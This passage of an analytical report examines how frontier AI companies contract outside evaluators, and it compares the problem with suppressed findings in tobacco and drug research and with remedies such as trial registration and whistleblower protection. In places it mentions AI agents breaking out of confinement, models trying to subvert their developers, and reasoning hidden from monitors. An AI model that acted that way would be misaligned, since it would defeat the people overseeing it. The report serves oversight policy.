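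Editing can also change a report without removing a conclusion. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, which relays Reuters, OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the report on the Hugging Face attack and removed non-public information. The researchers said the main conclusions stayed the same. Google's reviewers had also asked for a change of tone in the 2020 recommendation paper, and the published version no longer included its warning.

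On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, published in his newsletter thezvi. Apollo's terms are the most detailed and are better for the public than those of the summer pilot.

| | OpenAI's pilot with METR and Redwood | Anthropic's agreement with METR | OpenAI's agreement with Apollo |
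|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Two people for three weeks | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Code, documents and some technical staff | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers |
| Published result | A broad summary | METR's own assessments | Two reports |
| May they disclose redactions? | No | Yes, and dispute them | Yes, and explain how they affect the conclusions |

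OpenAI cannot ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. But Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule guards against rumours and honest mistakes, but it could also expose an employee, because OpenAI may be able to guess who the source was when Apollo asks for confirmation. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

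The other three agreements are narrower. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), although it had proposed a much broader survey. Transluce has six weeks to examine the company's alignment tests and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside the models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Its work may make the models safer, but it looks more like consulting than an independent check.

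Sam Altman pledged in September to match Anthropic's commitment to give evaluators employee-level access. Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI has not yet done so. The projects are short, the evaluators cannot read the company's Slack channels, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the four will check whether the company follows its own safety commitments, so outsiders still depend on employees to report broken commitments.

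The three dismissed researchers, who had been closely involved in METR's Hugging Face investigation, also consider the terms a retreat. Balesni recalled that he had seen auditors negotiate over small improvements in access and had asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" The three are in a dispute with OpenAI, but the published terms support their main point. OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase and could widen them later.

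### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. But RBC-Ukraine reports that the accord contains no clear instructions on how to conduct the reviews. A company could therefore hire an auditor for a narrow task, keep the report private and still claim to have honoured the pledge. More than 200 researchers signed an open letter asking for evaluators to have full independence, broad access and protection from retaliation by the companies.

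Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their own evaluators. A company that can compare candidates may pick the most lenient, even if none of them is dishonest. Suppose five evaluators would each mistakenly approve an unsafe monitoring system one time in five, independently of one another. If the company chose at random, it would get a mistaken approval 20% of the time. If it could predict each evaluator's conclusion and chose one who would approve the system whenever possible, the figure would be 67%.

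There is little sign that Anthropic or OpenAI has chosen METR because it is lenient. METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face, found flaws in OpenAI's monitors and disagreed with Anthropic about its warning threshold. Both companies kept working with it, though either could stop. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the permanent inspectors whom regulators place in large banks, but a bank can't choose its inspectors or dismiss them after a critical report.

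Anthropic says its evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR largely meets this standard. METR says it is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office, takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Those companies also give it a significant amount of free computing, as tokens for running their models. METR's *Updates* reports about $71 million in funding commitments over six months in 2026, so it could probably pay for some of that computing itself. Only the companies can give it access to their unreleased models, which gives them more power over METR than the free tokens do.

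Public funding could support evaluators that don't have donors like METR's. Giving a regulator the right to choose the evaluators would matter more, because a company can refuse access to even a well-funded evaluator.

### The argument over leaks

Companies fear that an evaluator's staff could take their secrets to a rival. METR works with both OpenAI and Anthropic, so the concern is reasonable. One proposal would stop people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This rule would make leaks less likely and have few drawbacks if it applied only to individuals. Extending it to whole organisations would force the few experienced evaluators to choose one company each, and nobody could compare how well different companies monitor their models.

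Evaluators are also targets for hackers. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public AI models. In May others probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information, but it considered both incidents near misses and spent more on security afterwards. An evaluator that held the designs of several companies' models would be an even more attractive target.

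METR already takes precautions against accidental leaks. METR (2026) says it gives each unreleased model a codename, which staff use even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it refers to. For each evaluation, staff keep a separate secret copy of the relevant code that only people working on that evaluation can open. These rules would not stop someone who wanted to sell a secret, but a company faces the same risk from its own employees.

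Anthropic also has a safety argument for redacting evidence. McCandlish defended the redactions to METR's November report by arguing that explaining exactly what was speeding up Anthropic's research would help others go faster too, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own opinion, had made the opposite case about six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She argues that nobody yet has settled methods for measuring whether people could lose control of an AI system, so an evaluator's verdict involves difficult scientific judgements. Readers who see only the verdict have to trust those judgements, but if they can see the evidence, they have to trust only that the evaluator isn't lying.

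Cotra adds that publishing evidence lets rival companies learn from one another's safety work and lets outside scientists take part. It would also expose evaluators who are incompetent, or whom a company chose because they were friendly. She accepts that evaluators will have to redact some material to protect intellectual property.

The November report is a hard case for both sides. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Cotra most wants readers to see this kind of evidence, but it concerned how to speed up AI research, so publishing it could have spread a capability finding. McCandlish's argument is much weaker for evidence about whether a monitor works, because a rival that copied a better monitor would make its models safer. A second evaluator could read the redacted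 evidence and publish whether it agreed with METR, which would test METR's judgement without revealing the evidence to competitors.

### When the excluded subject is the danger

Suppose Anthropic developed a model that used recurrent depth, the looping technique in GPT-6 Astra. METR could measure how well the model solved problems without writing out its reasoning, since that requires only access to the model. But if Anthropic kept the architecture secret, METR would struggle to work out how much of the hidden reasoning came from looping, or whether the next version would be much harder to monitor.

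To track hidden reasoning, Redwood Research suggested that an evaluator could check a company's figure for opaque serial depth by interviewing employees. This would not work under the current rules at Anthropic, which tells its employees not to discuss the architecture with METR, so they could not explain how they had calculated the figure. An employee who thought the architecture was dangerous also could not describe it in a warning to METR.

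Excluding a subject is worse for an evaluation than redacting it. When Anthropic redacts evidence that METR has seen, METR can tell readers how much its conclusions depend on the missing material. If Anthropic excludes a subject, METR never sees the material and can at most name the subject and explain which questions the exclusion leaves open.

A company could fix much of this without disclosing its full design. It could let one or two evaluators inspect the architecture on its premises, or let staff discuss with them only the features that affect monitorability. Failing that, it could give evaluators a signed statement of the model's opaque serial depth. If the figure was false, the company might be breaking SB 53, and an employee who knew could report it with legal protection.

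OpenAI's policy is more flexible on paper, because it says evaluators may receive source code if their work requires it. Apollo's project will test whether this holds in practice. Apollo has agreed to examine, among other claims, the claim that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind a model's attempt to subvert its developers. Whether it could depends partly on how much reasoning the architecture hides. The access OpenAI has promised for the first stage includes models, training data and monitoring records, but the published list does not mention architecture. Apollo has said its reports will include the questions it could not assess, so readers should be able to find out whether this was one of them.

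## Suppressed findings in other industries and the remedies tried

Outsiders know little about what AI companies have withheld, but lawsuits and official inquiries have exposed the internal files of tobacco and drug companies. Other industries have also tried most of the remedies now proposed for AI, and researchers have measured the effects of some.

### Nicotine research at Philip Morris

In 1980 the cigarette maker Philip Morris hired the psychologist Victor DeNoble to set up a laboratory in Richmond, Virginia. The company wanted a nicotine substitute that smokers would find as rewarding but that would be less harmful to the heart. In his *Written Direct Testimony of Victor J. DeNoble, II, Ph.D*, given in a later government lawsuit against the tobacco industry, DeNoble said he took the job because it might make cigarettes safer.

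Philip Morris kept the work secret from the start. For about two years DeNoble could not discuss it with colleagues outside the project, and the rats arrived at night or very early in the morning. Only senior managers could get copies of his reports.

Before they could judge a substitute, DeNoble and his colleague Paul Mele had to measure how rewarding nicotine was. In one experiment, rats could press a lever that delivered nicotine into a vein. They kept pressing it, and pressed more often when each dose was smaller. They stopped when given a drug that blocked nicotine's effects in the brain, but not when given one that blocked only its effects elsewhere in the body. Rats worked less hard for nicotine than for cocaine, and the experiment could not prove that nicotine was addictive. But government scientists used the same procedure to judge whether people were likely to abuse a drug.

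In January 1983 Philip Morris let DeNoble submit a paper on the experiment to the journal Psychopharmacology, which accepted it and planned to print it in September. That summer, managers told him to withdraw it. He recalled hearing that the work was sensitive and the timing wasn't right. The Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Lab* (1994) points out that the withdrawal coincided with a lawsuit by Rose Cipollone, a smoker with lung cancer. Tobacco lawyers argued that smokers had freely accepted the risk, so evidence of addiction would have hurt the industry's defence. The jury later found Philip Morris not liable, partly because it did not believe she had been addicted.

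One executive asked DeNoble why he should "risk a billion dollar industry on rats pressing a lever". In November 1983 another visited the laboratory and asked whether the experiment meant that nicotine was addictive, and a company lawyer told DeNoble not to answer. In April 1984, Philip Morris closed the laboratory without warning and told him to kill the animals. DeNoble testified that the company said it closed the laboratory because his work was "inconsistent with the industry's position in litigation".

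The company treated DeNoble's other findings according to how useful they were to it. It refused to let Mele publish evidence that rats became tolerant to nicotine and needed larger doses for the same effect. But it encouraged Mele and DeNoble to publish a study in which rats behaved normally after they stopped receiving nicotine, which suggested that the drug did not cause physical dependence. DeNoble said this was the only study the company ever encouraged him to publish.

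Philip Morris also supported DeNoble's research on acetaldehyde, another chemical in smoke, which made nicotine more rewarding to rats. The company gave the chemical a code name, and executives discussed using the result in a new product, though DeNoble did not know whether they did. This was the equivalent of a capability finding in AI research, while the lever-pressing result was closer to a safety finding.

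### How the nicotine findings came out

DeNoble had signed a lifelong confidentiality agreement. After leaving Philip Morris, he asked the company for permission to publish, and it refused. In 1986 he and Mele presented some of their results at two conferences and sent two papers to Psychopharmacology without permission. DeNoble accepted that companies keep products secret and delay papers while they apply for patents, but he objected to Philip Morris withholding this work "simply because the company didn't like what it said".

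The company's lawyer wrote to DeNoble twice and threatened legal action in the second letter. One of the papers had already gone to press, but DeNoble and Mele withdrew the lever-pressing paper for the second time in three years. DeNoble later told the Los Angeles Times that he feared a long court fight with a very large corporation.

The information reached Congress through Jack Henningfield, a scientist and friend whom DeNoble knew from his training. In 1983 DeNoble had sent him a draft of the paper, as researchers often do before submitting their work. In 1994, when the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was considering whether to regulate nicotine, its commissioner mentioned a rumour about experiments of this kind. Henningfield, who by then worked for the National Institute on Drug Abuse, remembered the draft and told him about it. A congressional subcommittee asked Philip Morris to release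 the two men from their promise of secrecy, and the company agreed. Psychopharmacology finally published the paper in 2006, twenty years after accepting it for the second time.

Philip Morris disputed their account. A senior vice-president said DeNoble had made his findings sound more dramatic over time (Los Angeles Times, 1994). The company also said it had not censored his research in general and had let him publish some studies of nicotine, according to the Deseret News' *Firm forced withdrawal of '83 study on nicotine*. Henry Waxman, the subcommittee's chairman, thought the company had a moral duty to publish the withdrawn paper but probably no legal one.

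In 2006 a federal judge ruled that the tobacco companies had "suppressed research" and destroyed documents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment and Remedial Order* held them liable under a federal law against racketeering. But the judge found that the government had not proved that the companies deliberately chose not to sell less hazardous cigarettes. DeNoble's belief that Philip Morris had never been committed to a safer product is therefore less well established than the suppression of his paper.

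### Betty Dong's thyroid-drug trial

Synthroid is a brand of levothyroxine, a hormone for people whose thyroid gland is underactive. In the 1980s it dominated a market worth $600 million a year, partly because its maker, Flint Laboratories, claimed that other versions were not equivalent. Flint asked Betty Dong of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) to test that claim. She seemed a safe choice because she had recently published a letter favouring Synthroid and one other brand. *Thyroid Storm* (Rennie, 1997), an editorial in the medical journal JAMA, describes what happened next.

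In May 1988 Dong signed a contract under which her data was "not to be published or otherwise released without written consent" from Flint. She assumed the clause was routine. Patients then took Synthroid and three competing products in random order, each for at least six weeks. By the end of 1990, Dong's team had found all four equivalent by the FDA's general criteria. The researchers calculated that switching to the other products might save $356 million a year.

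Boots, which had taken over Flint, spent the next four years trying to discredit the trial. It listed scores of supposed flaws and complained to the university's chancellor and several heads of department. UCSF investigated twice and found only minor problems. Dong submitted the paper to JAMA in April 1994, and the journal accepted it after five experts reviewed it. She withdrew it on 13 January 1995, twelve days before it was due to be published.

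One university lawyer had told her the clause was unlikely to cause trouble, but a new one advised her to withdraw the paper and said the university would not defend her team if Boots sued. Boots was selling its drug business at the time, and the Los Angeles Times (1997) notes that the paper could have harmed the sale. The German company BASF bought the business two months later for $1.4 billion and merged it into its subsidiary Knoll.

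Knoll's employees then published their own analysis of Dong's data, without acknowledging her team, and reached the opposite conclusion. The lead author was an associate editor of the journal that printed it.

The Wall Street Journal exposed the dispute in April 1996. That November the FDA told Knoll that it had made misleading claims for Synthroid while withholding Dong's results. Later that month Knoll agreed to stop blocking the paper. JAMA published it in April 1997, more than six years after the trial ended.

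Knoll's president said he had stopped "a flawed study that would have put millions of patients at risk". Rennie had a stake in the argument as an editor at JAMA, but he still conceded to the critics that individual patients' hormone levels differed between the four products, even though the averages were similar. That difference might matter to someone switching products. JAMA printed Knoll's objections alongside the paper so that doctors could weigh them.

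### Contract, hierarchy and loyalty

Contracts did the most to keep both findings hidden. DeNoble and Mele had new jobs and Philip Morris could no longer dismiss them, but their agreement with the company still stopped them from publishing the lever-pressing paper. Dong was also bound by a contract, though she never worked for Boots.

Hierarchy mattered more at Philip Morris, where the same managers could withdraw a paper, close a laboratory and offer its director a lesser job. Boots also tried to use Dong's superiors against her, but this failed while UCSF supported her. She gave in when the university would no longer pay to defend her.

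There is less evidence about loyalty. Philip Morris sent a former colleague of DeNoble and Mele to photograph them at one of the 1986 conferences, and the three went out for supper and beers afterwards. Their friendship evidently did not stop any of them from doing what he had come to the conference to do. Dong's field depended on money from Knoll, her opponent. The American Thyroid Association received more than 60% of its commercial sponsorship from Knoll, and the association's members narrowly voted against asking the company to allow publication.

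In both cases, someone outside the organisation learned of the finding, and then a public body with power over the company took an interest. The scientists could not get permission on their own. Findings that no outsider heard of would not appear in the record, so these two cases may make exposure look more likely than it is.

### Banning the sponsor's veto

The University of California already had a rule that should have protected Dong. It allowed sponsors 30 days to comment on a paper, and another 60 if they needed to file a patent, but no veto. The rule failed because the university did not require central checks of such contracts until 1993. Contracts elsewhere also restricted publication. Rennie cites a study of research centres run jointly by universities and companies, in which 35% of agreements let the sponsor delete information from papers and 53% let the sponsor delay publication.

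Universities became stricter. In a survey of American medical schools that Michelle Mello and colleagues published in 2005, more than 85% of the administrators responsible for contracts with sponsors said they would refuse to let a sponsor decide whether to publish. The contracts they sign may be less strict. Refusing such terms costs little and takes effect before anyone has found anything unwelcome, but the institution must be able to afford to turn a sponsor away.

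Few AI evaluators are in a position to refuse a veto over publication, since only the developer can give them access to an unreleased model. Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers need the company's approval to publish, so they are in much the same position as Dong. METR, which has its own donors, obtained better terms. If all the main evaluators jointly refused to accept a veto, that would protect the weaker ones, much as a university-wide rule protects a junior scientist.

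### Registering tests in advance

A medical researcher can measure many outcomes and report the one that looks best. To prevent this, researchers now enter a trial in a public register and state its main outcome in advance. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by one American government institute. None of the trials from before 2000 had registered before publication, but all of the later ones had.

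| Result on the main outcome | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Significant benefit | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No significant effect | 12 (40%) | 22 (88%) |
| Significant harm | 1 (3%) | 1 (4%) |
| All trials | 30 | 25 |

Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on an outcome other than their main one. If the researchers had been free to choose which outcome to emphasise, about half of the later trials might have looked successful, close to the share before 2000. Kaplan and Irvin also checked whether later trials had compared new drugs with more effective alternatives, but about the same share used a placebo in both periods.

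Even so, the study cannot separate the effect of registration from that of other changes around 2000. Fewer good heart drugs may have been left to discover, for example. Eighteen of the 25 later trials had also started before 2000, when the register, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened to the public. Registration could have stopped researchers in those trials from switching outcomes late, but it could not have influenced the original design. The fall from 57% to 8% is therefore better read as an upper limit on what registration achieved.

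Registers also have gaps. From 2005, leading medical journals refused to publish new trials that had not been registered. Yet *Registration of published randomized trials*, which combined 19 studies covering 5,144 trials, found that the share registered rose only from 25% in 2005 to 52% in 2015. Even fewer trials have their results reported. ClinicalTrials.gov added a results database in 2007, and *Update on the clinical trial landscape* reports that results were posted for 36% of completed trials from that year, compared with 9% to 25% for earlier years. Not all of these trials were legally required to post results, but a register will miss many findings if most people can ignore it.

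An AI company usually wants its safety tests to find nothing, so its temptation is the opposite of a drug company's. Suppose a model is dangerous and each version of a test has a 70% chance of revealing this. A company that ran five independent versions would have an 83% chance of getting at least one reassuring result, which it could publish alone. Registration would help if the company had to list every version before running it.

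A register of AI safety tests would first need tests that can be defined in advance. This is feasible for a fixed set of questions about biological weapons, but harder for a search for deceptive behaviour, in which testers follow up whatever looks odd. Testers could still register the model, the time allowed and the result that would count as a failure, then publicly record any changes. The register would also need someone who can turn away those who don't use it. Medical journals can do this to some extent by rejecting unregistered trials, but AI companies publish system cards on their own websites and don't need an editor's consent. A regulator or a large government customer would have to enforce registration instead.

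Nobody appears to run a public register of safety tests on frontier AI models. The closest recent proposals deal with reporting. In 2025, Tegan McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM, a standard for what a company should disclose about its chemical and biological tests so that readers can judge them, but a company could describe one test perfectly and leave out another. Redwood's 2026 proposal on hidden reasoning comes closer, because it would also cover prototypes that never go on sale. The safety plans that California requires could serve as registrations if companies named particular tests and pass marks in them.

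### Hotlines and the cost of retaliation

The best field evidence on internal reporting comes from *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), by Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch, who obtained records from NAVEX, a company that runs hotlines for other firms. Firms whose hotline use was one standard deviation higher had about 7% fewer lawsuits over the next three years and paid about 20% less to settle them.

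Stubben and Welch did not assign hotlines at random, so good management could explain both the reports and the lack of lawsuits. Most hotline reports concern ordinary staff matters, which managers can fix without giving up a product. The two OpenAI employees who warned about poor monitoring before the attack on Hugging Face reached executives, but without success. A hotline helps most when managers do not know about a problem and would want to solve it. Managers at AI companies may often be unaware of a problem, but it is doubtful that they would want to solve it when that means delaying a launch.

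In *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (2021), Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos tested whether people report more when they have less to lose. American states changed their unemployment benefits at different times and by different amounts, which altered how much employees stood to lose if they were fired. When benefits became more generous, employees made more complaints to the federal workplace safety agency. This is stronger causal evidence than the hotline study, because a firm's management style does not determine its state's benefits.

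Unemployment benefit replaces a large part of an ordinary wage, but only a tiny part of what an AI researcher could lose. The equivalent for a researcher would be a contract that lets dismissed staff keep their shares, or a fund that pays their legal costs. DeNoble's case suggests that legal costs matter too. Philip Morris kept him on the payroll until he found another job, but two years later he withdrew his paper because he could not face a lawsuit.

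### Sharing the fine

Reward programmes pay insiders out of the money their reports bring in. In *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?* (2023), the economist Jetson Leder-Luis studied successful lawsuits in which whistleblowers had accused health care providers of overcharging Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people. The lawsuits recovered $1.9 billion. He compared spending on the treatments involved with spending on others, and estimated that the lawsuits saved Medicare almost $19 billion by discouraging further overcharging. Because he chose successful cases, his results show what a good report can be worth but are a poor guide to the typical one.

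In these lawsuits, a court could work out how much money the government had lost, because Medicare keeps a record of every bill. Few AI cases would have this advantage, since a failed safety test may cause no loss until there is an accident. If Waxman was right that Philip Morris had no legal duty to publish, DeNoble also could not have claimed a share of a fine.

New AI laws in California and the EU allow fines of very different sizes, and neither law currently provides for whistleblower rewards. California's SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If the state gave a whistleblower 30% of the maximum, the reward would be $300,000, a tenth of what the researcher in the earlier reporting example stood to lose. The EU can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600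 million, and a 10% share would be $60 million.

American law may already offer AI employees a remedy in one narrow situation. If a company sold a model to the federal government after lying about safety tests that the contract required, an employee might be able to sue under the False Claims Act, which whistleblowers also use in Medicare cases.

### Confidential incident reports in aviation

In December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood their clearance to approach Dulles airport, near Washington, and flew into a mountain. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. They reported it to United, which warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

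The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by inviting pilots to report such incidents. Pilots were wary because the FAA could also suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA began collecting the reports instead, through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Its staff analyse each report, remove identifying details, and send out warnings. The FAA also waives penalties for most accidental violations if the person reports within ten days, though not for crimes or accidents. NASA has received more than two million reports and says it has never revealed a reporter's identity.

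The reports show that people will admit to errors in large numbers if they trust the recipient and gain some protection by doing so. But no experiment shows how many accidents the system has prevented, and flying became much safer over the same period for many other reasons, including better aircraft. NASA also cannot use the number of reports to measure how common a mistake is, because pilots choose whether to report.

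NASA earned that trust because it understood aviation and could not punish anyone. AI has no obvious equivalent. California and the European AI Office both collect reports under laws that also provide for fines, and METR depends on the companies' cooperation. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a centre that would pass reports of flaws to every developer affected, and legal protection for researchers who find flaws in good faith. Sharing reports this way would address the failure that led to the Flight 514 crash, but the proposal is aimed mainly at outsiders who test released models.

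Anonymity would also be harder to preserve. Removing the names from a report hides one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but a description of a runaway AI agent might identify which of five companies it came from, and perhaps which team. The recipient might have to publish only general lessons and share the details confidentially with the other developers. That could still be useful. If OpenAI did catch its agents breaking out of confinement before the Hugging Face attack, other companies could have learned what to look for from a confidential warning, as TWA could have from United's report.

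### Measured harms and forecasts

One objection to this whole comparison is that many warnings about AI are forecasts about models that do not exist yet, whereas Dong had measured how four drugs behaved and the United crew knew they had nearly hit a mountain. Nobody can yet check whether such forecasts are true, and a company that declines to publish an employee's prediction of catastrophe may simply disagree with it.

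In 1983, DeNoble and his managers had to judge what an animal experiment implied for people, five years before the surgeon general declared nicotine addictive. "You cannot prove addiction from a rat," he told Congress in 1994, the Los Angeles Times reported, though he thought the result was a strong sign that more work was needed. AI safety researchers face a similar problem when a model misbehaves in an artificial test. The difference is that smoking had already killed a great many people, so its general danger was well established even though its mechanism was still disputed.

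The objection weakens some remedies more than others. Registration applies only to tests, rewards only to proven violations, and incident reports only to incidents, so none of them suits a researcher whose only evidence is an argument about future models. Paying for forecasts could also encourage people to exaggerate. Contracts without a publication veto and protection against retaliation can also cover forecasts, because nobody has to decide in advance whether a forecast is right.

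Most serious forecasts also rest on something a company has measured. For example, a researcher who predicts that a new design will make a model's reasoning unreadable may be relying on a prototype whose reasoning was already harder to follow than its predecessor's. Outsiders can debate the prediction, but they cannot reproduce the measurement if the company keeps the prototype private.
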